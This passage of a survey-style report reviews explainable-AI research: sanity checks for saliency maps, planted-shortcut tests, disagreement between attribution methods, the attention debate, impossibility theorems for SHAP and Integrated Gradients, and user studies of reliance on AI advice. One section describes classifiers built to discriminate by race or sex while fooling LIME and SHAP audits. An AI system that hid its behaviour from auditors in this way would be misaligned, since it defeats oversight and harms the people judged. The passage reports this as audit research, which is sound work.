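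The catalyst theory explains little about the four methods in the table, though. LIME was public six months before DARPA issued its call in August 2016. Grad-CAM followed the call by only two months, so most of the work probably began earlier. The call could have influenced Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but their papers give other sufficient motives, chiefly that existing attribution methods lacked properties a sensible method should have. The theory is more plausible for what came afterwards, such as the rapid growth of research that applied, compared and criticised these methods.

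Growth in the use of explanation methods wouldn't by itself show that the funding caused it, because the spread of deep learning and changes in the law also encouraged their use. The European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018, which started a long argument about whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A bank that installed SHAP in 2019 might have done so because of its regulator, without ever having heard of DARPA.

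Citations to the program are also weak evidence of its influence. Many later papers mention DARPA's program in their opening paragraphs, but researchers often do this to show that a topic is important after they have already decided to work on it. Better evidence would come from records made at the time, such as a company's design document that names the program as a reason for adding explanations, or a student's research proposal that changed direction after DARPA's call for proposals. Interviews with maintainers of the main packages could also help establish whether XAI teams contributed code or reported faults, although people's memories of what influenced them ten years ago are not very reliable.

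The most convincing test would use DARPA's own files on the bids it evaluated in 2016. Some bidders must have come close to winning, and one could compare what the narrow winners and the narrow losers did over the next five years. If the losers mostly dropped explanation research, the money made a difference to the people who got it. If they kept going at nearly the same rate, the call itself may have drawn them into the field, which would support the catalyst claim, or they may have planned to do the work anyway, which would count against it. To tell which, one would have to look at what the losers were publishing before the call.

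Acknowledgements record who paid for a paper, but not what would have happened without the money. A professor with three grants may list all of them on a paper that only one supported, and if that one had fallen through, she might have funded the student from another. The LIME paper also thanks Scott Lundberg, a student at the same university who later developed SHAP, for helpful discussions. Those discussions, which no funder can take credit for, may have mattered more to the history of explanation methods than some of the grants did.

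## Which methods were found unfaithful?

Guided Backpropagation, a method for drawing saliency maps, did worst in the faithfulness tests of this period. Its maps hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have more mixed records, depending heavily on what the user wants to know. Most of the tests date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers or small models for tables and text, so they provide little evidence of how well the same methods would explain a large language model.

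### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map depicts what a network has learned, then destroying what the network learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this. The researchers drew a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers, and drew the map again. They then randomised the layer below, and continued until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier.

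They also scrambled the training labels instead of the weights. A network can memorise random labels for thousands of pictures (theirs matched more than 95 percent of the training labels), but it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method draws much the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't be explaining how the network connects pictures with labels.

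Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. In the simple model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, the gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes when they do. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, and its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. The combined map is attractive because it shows details such as a tiger cat's stripes and ears, but those details come from Guided Backpropagation.

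Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. The two looked strikingly similar. An edge map of a bird will highlight the bird, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird may take the highlighting as confirmation.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. When the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the ranking of pixels lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the outline of the bird survived several rounds of randomising when they ignored the signs, as many heat maps do. The outline survives because of the baseline. Black pixels always score zero against a black baseline, so even a random network produces a digit-shaped map for a white digit on a black background.

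A method can pass this test and still be unfaithful, because its maps can change with the weights and be wrong about both networks. Adebayo and colleagues presented their checks as tests to run before using a method, not as a verdict on it.

The failures are also open to challenge. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, and compared a network trained to name the shape with one trained to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for the trained networks, so it passed. With only one object in the picture, a faithful map and an edge map may both outline that object and so be hard to tell apart. This is a good reason not to say that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether, but developers with ordinary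 one-object photographs still can't use its maps to tell a trained network from a random one, which is a serious defect in a debugging tool.

The test has become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted it to software that locates objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it on a newer type of image model designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes. Because the model's maps changed a good deal after randomising, the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, for the reason above.

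### Shortcuts that nobody was looking for

Many developers want explanations so they can catch models that have learned shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

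To find out whether explanations would help her, they built models with known faults. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class, in data sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs. They then added the same signal to new pictures from other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85 percent of these pictures switched to the class trained with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did. They therefore knew the right explanation for a faulty model in advance, which is rare in this field.

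When the picture contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps did reasonably well. On the hand X-rays, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the maps for many noisy copies of a picture) scored 0.65 to 0.67 for similarity to the correct map, where 1 means identical. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For normal models, the four methods' maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to a map of the tag alone. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight.

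The engineer's problem is worse if she doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and normal models gave for such X-rays, and concluded that she wouldn't detect the fault from the maps. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity on hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. The maps did differ, but she has no normal model to compare hers with, and she would have to know which differences matter.

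They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only if the user thought to test for those features. In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, none of the methods led participants who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts to clearly reject a faulty model.

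*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, claiming that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes another way to measure how much explanations differ between faulty and normal models, one that works for every type of explanation. Both results could be right, since a statistical comparison of many explanations can detect a difference that an engineer looking at a few heat maps would miss.

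The best evidence that explanations can find shortcuts comes from *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). In it, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The positive and negative training images came from different sources, so the networks could classify them by any feature that distinguished the sources. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, outside the lungs. The researchers also used a second network to alter X-rays so that the classifier would label them positive or negative, and the alterations revealed similar features.

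This was a success, and it would have mattered if a hospital had relied on the networks. It is also consistent with the 2022 tests, which found that maps work best for visible signals the user already suspects. DeGrave and colleagues had reason to be suspicious because the networks had failed at other hospitals, and their pictures contained the markers. They also didn't rely on the maps alone. The failure at other hospitals would have been enough to keep the networks out of use, but the explanations helped show why they failed, which a developer needs to know to collect better data.

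### Heat maps compared with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that they tested seven methods on 10 common conditions, and that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. According to the 2022 paper's abstract, Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on conditions that were small or had complex shapes. This isn't surprising, because its map is made of coarse cells and a small lesion may fit inside one.

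A low score for agreement with doctors doesn't show that a heat map is unfaithful. If a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's tag on the image, a faithful map will highlight the tag and score zero. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes heat maps as a way for doctors to see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do. A map can only do that if it can highlight areas the doctors wouldn't choose, so agreement with doctors can't measure its faithfulness.

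The benchmark is still useful in practice because it tests whether a doctor can use the map to find the disease. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident, so some of the poor scores probably reflect the model's weakness on hard images rather than a fault in the map.

Other researchers make the opposite mistake and treat agreement with doctors as evidence in the model's favor. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray classifier, and rated their clinical plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly, though maps of its errors would have been more useful for finding shortcuts. Even so, 9 percent of the maps visibly highlighted an irrelevant part of the image.

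### A model built to deceive

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from a regulator who queries its model and checks it with LIME or SHAP. On three public data sets, they built classifiers that decided real cases almost entirely by race or sex, yet the LIME and SHAP explanations mostly pointed to harmless features. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

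The weakness is that both methods learn about a model from artificial inputs, on which it may behave differently than it does on real people. Defenders of conditional filling-in make the related complaint that SHAP runs models on combinations of features that never occur. Slack and colleagues argue that this statistical problem also makes fraud possible.

Their result depends on a builder who wants to deceive, so it gives an honest engineer little reason to distrust SHAP when she debugs her own model. It is a nearly decisive objection to regulators relying on these explanations, because the firms with the most to hide have the strongest motive to cheat. Comparing the decisions for real applicants of different races would have exposed these classifiers at once, without any explanation method. Researchers were still looking for a technical defence when *SHLIME* (2025) proposed one.

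### When explanations disagree

Two explanations of the same decision often give different reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they often ran into this. One had seen two explanations of the same refusal that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards it or against it.

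Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news text and photographs. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

where $\text{top}_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features in explanation $E$. Stricter measures also require the features to have the same rank or the same sign.

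Agreement between methods varied widely. For news sentences, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 when the top 11 words had to appear in the same positions in both rankings. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.90. For rankings of individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

Some of the apparent agreement means little. COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average. Measures that use rank and sign are more informative for these data, and they showed more disagreement.

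Disagreement doesn't prove that any explanation is unfaithful, because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected because only the second pair accounts for how far a feature is from zero or from a baseline. For example, an extra dollar of income may barely change an applicant's score even though her total income contributed a lot to it.

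Users who see two conflicting lists of "important" features have no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations, and the participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the conflicting pairs that included it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 people who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

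*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could help if the training produces a simpler model, since Krishna and colleagues found less disagreement for simpler models. But explanations can agree and all be wrong, so the developer would still have to test them against the model.

### Are attention weights explanations?

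The dispute over attention weights was about what a faithful explanation is. These weights set how heavily a language model draws on each word, and many papers had presented them to explain the model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left the model's prediction almost unchanged. If a model makes the same prediction about a film review whether its attention is on "dreadful" or on "the", it's hard to see how the attention explains the prediction.

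Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter argued in their reply the same year, *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the answer depends on how explanation is defined. Finding a second set of weights refutes the first only if an explanation has to be the sole possible account of a decision, rather than one of several that fit.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace's experiment changed the attention weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the model alone, even though a model learns all its weights together. They instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, then used the attention weights from these models to guide a much simpler model. The original weights worked better than the alternatives, so they did contain information about which words mattered for the task. On some data sets, however, a model with equal attention on every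 word did about as well as the original, and in those cases attention can't explain much under either definition.

Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that Jain and Wallace hadn't shown attention to be useless. But a loan applicant or an auditor usually wants to know what caused the decision, so the stricter definition is the relevant one for them. Correlation with gradients is weak evidence for either side because gradient methods disagree with each other.

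The network also mixes information between words before it applies attention. The internal state at "the" may already contain much of the information from "dreadful", so a high weight at one position doesn't mean the word there was what mattered. This may explain why such different weights could produce the same prediction.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not guaranteed to do better than guessing on some common questions. These questions are about what would happen if a feature changed somewhat, such as whether an applicant should pay off some of her debt.

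Suppose two loan models score an applicant using only her existing debt. Model A's score rises steadily with debt. Model B's score rises to a peak of 70 points at $3,000 of debt, then falls.

| Existing debt | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (the baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| $4,000 | 56 | 65 |
| $5,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| $6,000 | 64 | 55 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute +20 to her debt in both models, because 60 is 20 more than the baseline's 40. But paying off $1,000 would lower her score under model A and raise it under model B, so someone who sees only the "+20" can't tell which model the bank has.

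The theorem covers every method with two properties. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[f(X)\big]$$

where $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one example or many. In a linear method, if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM lack at least one of them, so the theorem does not apply to them.

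The theorem also requires that the features vary continuously and that the baseline include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and in a different way further away. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this condition. Tree models, on which financial firms mostly use SHAP, produce steps rather than sloping lines, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. However, the debt example works just as well with steps, so this exclusion offers little reassurance.

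Suppose a user has some rule for reading the scores, such as treating a positive score as a sign that more of the feature would help. Let the sensitivity be the chance that the rule detects an effect that is there, and the specificity the chance that it correctly reports none, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then for every possible rule

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

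and a coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem's weakness is that it concerns the worst case, and training a bank's model may rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained 10 networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images, then changed one feature at a time and recorded the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but not on images.

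The image results matter less than the others because the features were single pixels, and few people want to know what brightening one pixel would do. The results for tables are more troubling because people do use SHAP scores to infer what changing a feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

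The theorem does not apply to several useful questions. The gradient gives the right answer for a very small change, and all the methods tested recover the behaviour of a linear model. SHAP's attributions sum by definition to the difference between an applicant's score and a chosen baseline, though each feature's share still depends on the rule used to divide the total.

The user can also skip the explanation and query the model. To check whether a feature matters, she can change it at random $n$ times and see whether the output moves. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a test never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability at least

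$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change she allows, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect she cares about, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the output can change. With a 5 percent change, a 1 percent effect and $L = 1$, five queries find the effect 92 percent of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for a watermark of 10 pixels it is about 20,000 queries. For a loan applicant with one question about her debt, though, direct testing is both cheaper and more reliable than a SHAP chart.

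*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of closely related features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" appears to mean only that the ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose income and credit limit rise and fall together, and a bank retrains its model every month. One month's model may rely mostly on income and the next month's on credit limit, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would then have to change between months, so it wouldn't be stable. Software has checked the four-line proof, so the logic is probably sound. The proof doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes any single model, but a bank that tells customers "income matters most" should check whether that still holds after retraining.

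### Should people use simpler models instead?

Problems like these led Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, to reject post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using inherently interpretable models instead. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box model on every input could simply replace it, so a separate explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. As Slack and colleagues summarise her view, post-hoc explanations need not be faithful, and they present correlations instead of the original computation. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and income.

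Some of the evidence on accuracy supports her. Krishna and colleagues say that complex models are often more accurate, but their own results on tabular data don't show this. When they predicted defendants' risk categories from the COMPAS data, logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve, was right 84 percent of the time, and so was a neural network with four hidden layers. On a set of German loan applications, logistic regression was right 74 percent of the time and the network 70 percent. That gap is eight people in a test set of 200, too few to show that the simple model was better. But a bank that chose the network would have taken on the problems of explaining it without gaining any accuracy.

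Her argument is much weaker for images and text. A points table can't take pixels as input, and Krishna and colleagues didn't try a simple model on their photographs. Researchers can build networks that are easier to follow, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* did, but a loan officer still couldn't calculate such a network's output by hand. Somebody also has to check that its built-in explanations are accurate.

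Rudin's point about faithfulness is also narrower than it seems, because it only rules out a simple explanation that is right about everything the model does. A simple statement such as "the model would have approved this loan if the postcode had been different" can still be entirely true of one case. Anyone who can query the model can check that statement, however complicated the model is.

A readable model may still discriminate. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars and computer scientists who argue that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because harmless-looking features can stand in for race. A points table that uses postcode has this problem. An auditor can at least see that the table uses postcode and how many points it carries, while with an opaque model she must first find out whether postcode matters.

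For tabular data, Rudin's advice is a sensible default, and anyone who wants to use an opaque model should have to show that it is more accurate. Firms that buy their models from suppliers may not be able to choose.

### Results by method

Only tests that compare an explanation with the model's own behaviour bear directly on faithfulness, so the table marks the two that don't.

| Method | Test | Result |
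|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Scrambled weights and labels, 2018 | Passed |
| Plain gradients | Effect of changing one feature, 2022 | Right for very small changes; above guessing on some tables, near guessing on images |
| Grad-CAM | Scrambled weights and labels, 2018 | Passed |
| Grad-CAM and six other saliency methods | Locating disease on X-rays, 2022 (not a test of faithfulness) | Worse than radiologists |
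| Guided Backpropagation | Scrambled weights and labels, 2018 | Failed; passed a modified version in 2021 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Scrambled weights and labels, 2018 | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients | Scrambled weights and labels, 2018 | Mixed: signs changed, outlines remained |
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Effect of changing one feature, 2022 | No guarantee of beating a guess; near guessing in almost all experiments |
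| LIME | Effect of changing one feature, 2022 | Above guessing on some tables, near guessing on images |
| LIME and SHAP | Classifier built to hide discrimination, 2019 | Both fooled, LIME more easily |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation | Planted shortcuts, 2022 | Found a visible tag when it was in the picture, with many false alarms; unreliable for blur |
| TCAV | Planted shortcuts, 2022 | Found visible signals that the user named; struggled with blur |
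| LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods | Agreement with one another, 2022 (not a test of faithfulness) | From near-perfect to none, depending on the data and the pair |
| Attention weights | Alternative weights with the same prediction, 2019 | Disputed; depends on the definition of explanation |

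## Did explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

In most controlled experiments, explanations made people accept more of an AI system's advice without making them better at noticing when it was wrong. People sometimes did better after careful training in how to use the explanations, or when an explanation let them check an answer quickly. A loan officer glancing at a bar chart of feature scores usually has neither that training nor a quick way to check the answer.

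### The XAI program's own studies

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how Charles River Analytics, one of DARPA's developer teams, trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar until it regularly finished most of the first level. The agent seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on", so they changed the game and recorded how the agent reacted. Its reactions made no sense, and this left the researchers with no good reasons to give for its moves.

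The researchers spent a long time looking for faults in their explanation software before they suspected the agent, which played the game Amidar. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for avoiding enemies, so an explanation about avoiding enemies would have been plausible but false. Agents trained with other methods were also brittle, to different degrees. In a test of balancing a pole from unfamiliar starting positions, the training method used for Amidar succeeded 82 percent of the time and another method 92 percent. A developer would want to know about this brittleness before deploying a system, even though it gives users no reason to trust the system.

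For its final user study, the team used a small custom game in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. In one version, the helper stopped fighting if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could lure the enemies elsewhere.

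Players formed badly wrong ideas about the helper, and these were hard to correct. Some saw a few failures, decided it was terrible, and wouldn't use it. Others said it was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. The researchers responded with a guided tutorial in which players read explanations aloud, interpreted them, and compared examples of good and bad behaviour.

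After the explanations, players better understood when the helper would fail, chose better when to use it, and scored higher. This is the program's most direct evidence of appropriate reliance. Druce and colleagues compared the same people before and after, so practice may account for some of the gain, although they found no significant improvement without explanations. Their account omits the number of players. The planted faults were also unusually easy to explain because, unlike the Amidar agent's real faults, each followed a rule that fits in a sentence.

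### A procedure for using explanations

Oregon State University's team tried several kinds of explanation before concluding that people needed a method for using them. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and then wrote down how they thought it worked.

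Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. Predictions were erratic in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. In a smaller study of 22 people, participants made 48 comments that drew on the explanations when the agent planned ahead and could show the moves it had considered, compared with 20 when the agent didn't plan.

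The team then adapted the after-action review, a debriefing procedure developed by the US Army in the 1970s. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested it on 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022). They flipped a coin to assign 33 people to the review and 32 to a comparison group. Everyone watched an agent lose a game and saw the same diagram of its planning, including the moves it considered and its predicted chances of winning. The review group also had to work through the diagram row by row, answering set questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change.

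The diagrams contained 10 known errors. One error was that the agent expected to face two new enemy units from a building that could produce only one per round. The researchers measured recall (the share of the 10 errors that a person found) and precision (the share of a person's reports that described real errors).

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
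| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review helped a lot, but people who used it still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and most of their reports were wrong. Their average recall was about three times that of people without the review. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities.

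Both groups had explanations, so the trial measured the benefit of the procedure. The extra questions may have helped simply by making people look longer and more carefully. Participants also knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, whereas a loan officer has to decide whether there is a problem at all. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an explanation is a learning activity. That is a sensible reading of their results, but it means explanations take much more work than DARPA's promise of understandable systems suggests, because somebody has to teach each group of users.

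The Berkeley team found that taking users' advice raised trust more than explanations alone did. This fits earlier research on forecasting, in which people accepted an algorithm more readily if they could modify its predictions. Letting users advise a system might also improve its decisions when they know something it doesn't, but the reported result concerns only trust.

### A model with nothing hidden

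An explanation can fail to help because it is unfaithful to the model, as many of the methods tested between 2018 and 2022 were. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out this cause by showing people the model itself. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results.

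The main experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's full calculation and others saw only its prediction. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. A further group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so differences between the groups with a model could only come from how the researchers presented it. Ten of the test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

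People who saw the calculation for the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, which is the kind of understanding DARPA's program had hoped to measure. But they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the calculation were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

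The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their last experiment, they added a note for some participants flagging the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation almost disappeared. In another experiment, people gave their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A bank could adopt either measure without any research on explanation, for example by flagging applicants who are unlike those in the training data.

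The participants were members of the public working for small payments, and the finding about errors rests on very few apartments. A professional valuer might notice that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom whatever else was on the screen. But the experiments show that people who understand a model better don't automatically use it better.

### Do explanations improve on showing the AI's confidence?

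Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) noted that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. The table shows four of the paper's examples, with the results for people who used the AI with explanations.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
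|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every case, the person would have done better by accepting everything the AI recommended, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy would let the AI decide alone. An explanation that persuades people to accept more advice from such a system raises their accuracy even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

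Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for reviews and a written argument for logic questions.

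People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't significantly increase that advantage compared with showing the AI's confidence score. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The researchers also tried explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence. People saw the case for the AI's answer and, when its confidence was low, the case for an alternative as well. This seemed to move people's agreement with the AI in the right direction but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The comparison with confidence matters to a funder because a confidence score is much cheaper to produce than an explanation, although it can also mislead people when the system is confident but wrong.

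### Professionals with explanations

Members of the public might lack the knowledge to judge an explanation, so experiments with professionals are a fairer test of what DARPA promised. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the most informative one here. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

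Clinicians without AI were right 73.0 percent of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Other models were deliberately biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations.

The 2.3-point difference (from unrounded figures) wasn't statistically significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but they didn't protect clinicians from a biased model, which is when a hospital would most want them to work. The clinicians were answering an online survey, though, and a doctor seeing the patient in person would have other ways to notice a mistake.

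The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7 percent of those assessed) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

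Results from finance and academic publishing are similar. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company. The analysts reviewed past online purchases that the company already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and a method for tree models gave no improvement over the model's score alone. This test is stronger than most because it used real analysts and transactions. But the analysts took part between their normal duties, which makes it hard to collect enough decisions to detect a small benefit.

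In another experiment, people had to match documents, as a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, yet they made significantly worse decisions. Chen and Talwalkar then highlighted passages the two documents shared, and people did better than with either the ordinary explanations or no highlights. These highlights helped by giving people the information about the documents that the task required, not by explaining how the model had reached its answer.

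A favourable result may also come from a study that tested whether people accept correct advice but not whether they reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct. A clinician who accepted all of it would have got a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that performance could suffer when a real algorithm makes mistakes.

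### Why accuracy can rise without better judgement

For a yes-or-no decision, a person's accuracy with AI advice depends on three numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,c + (1-a)\,r$$

Here $a$ is the share of the AI's advice that is right, $c$ is how often the person accepts right advice, and $r$ is how often she rejects wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means both $c$ and $r$ are high. An explanation that makes her accept more advice, whether right or wrong, raises $c$ and lowers $r$. If the AI is usually right, the gain outweighs the loss.

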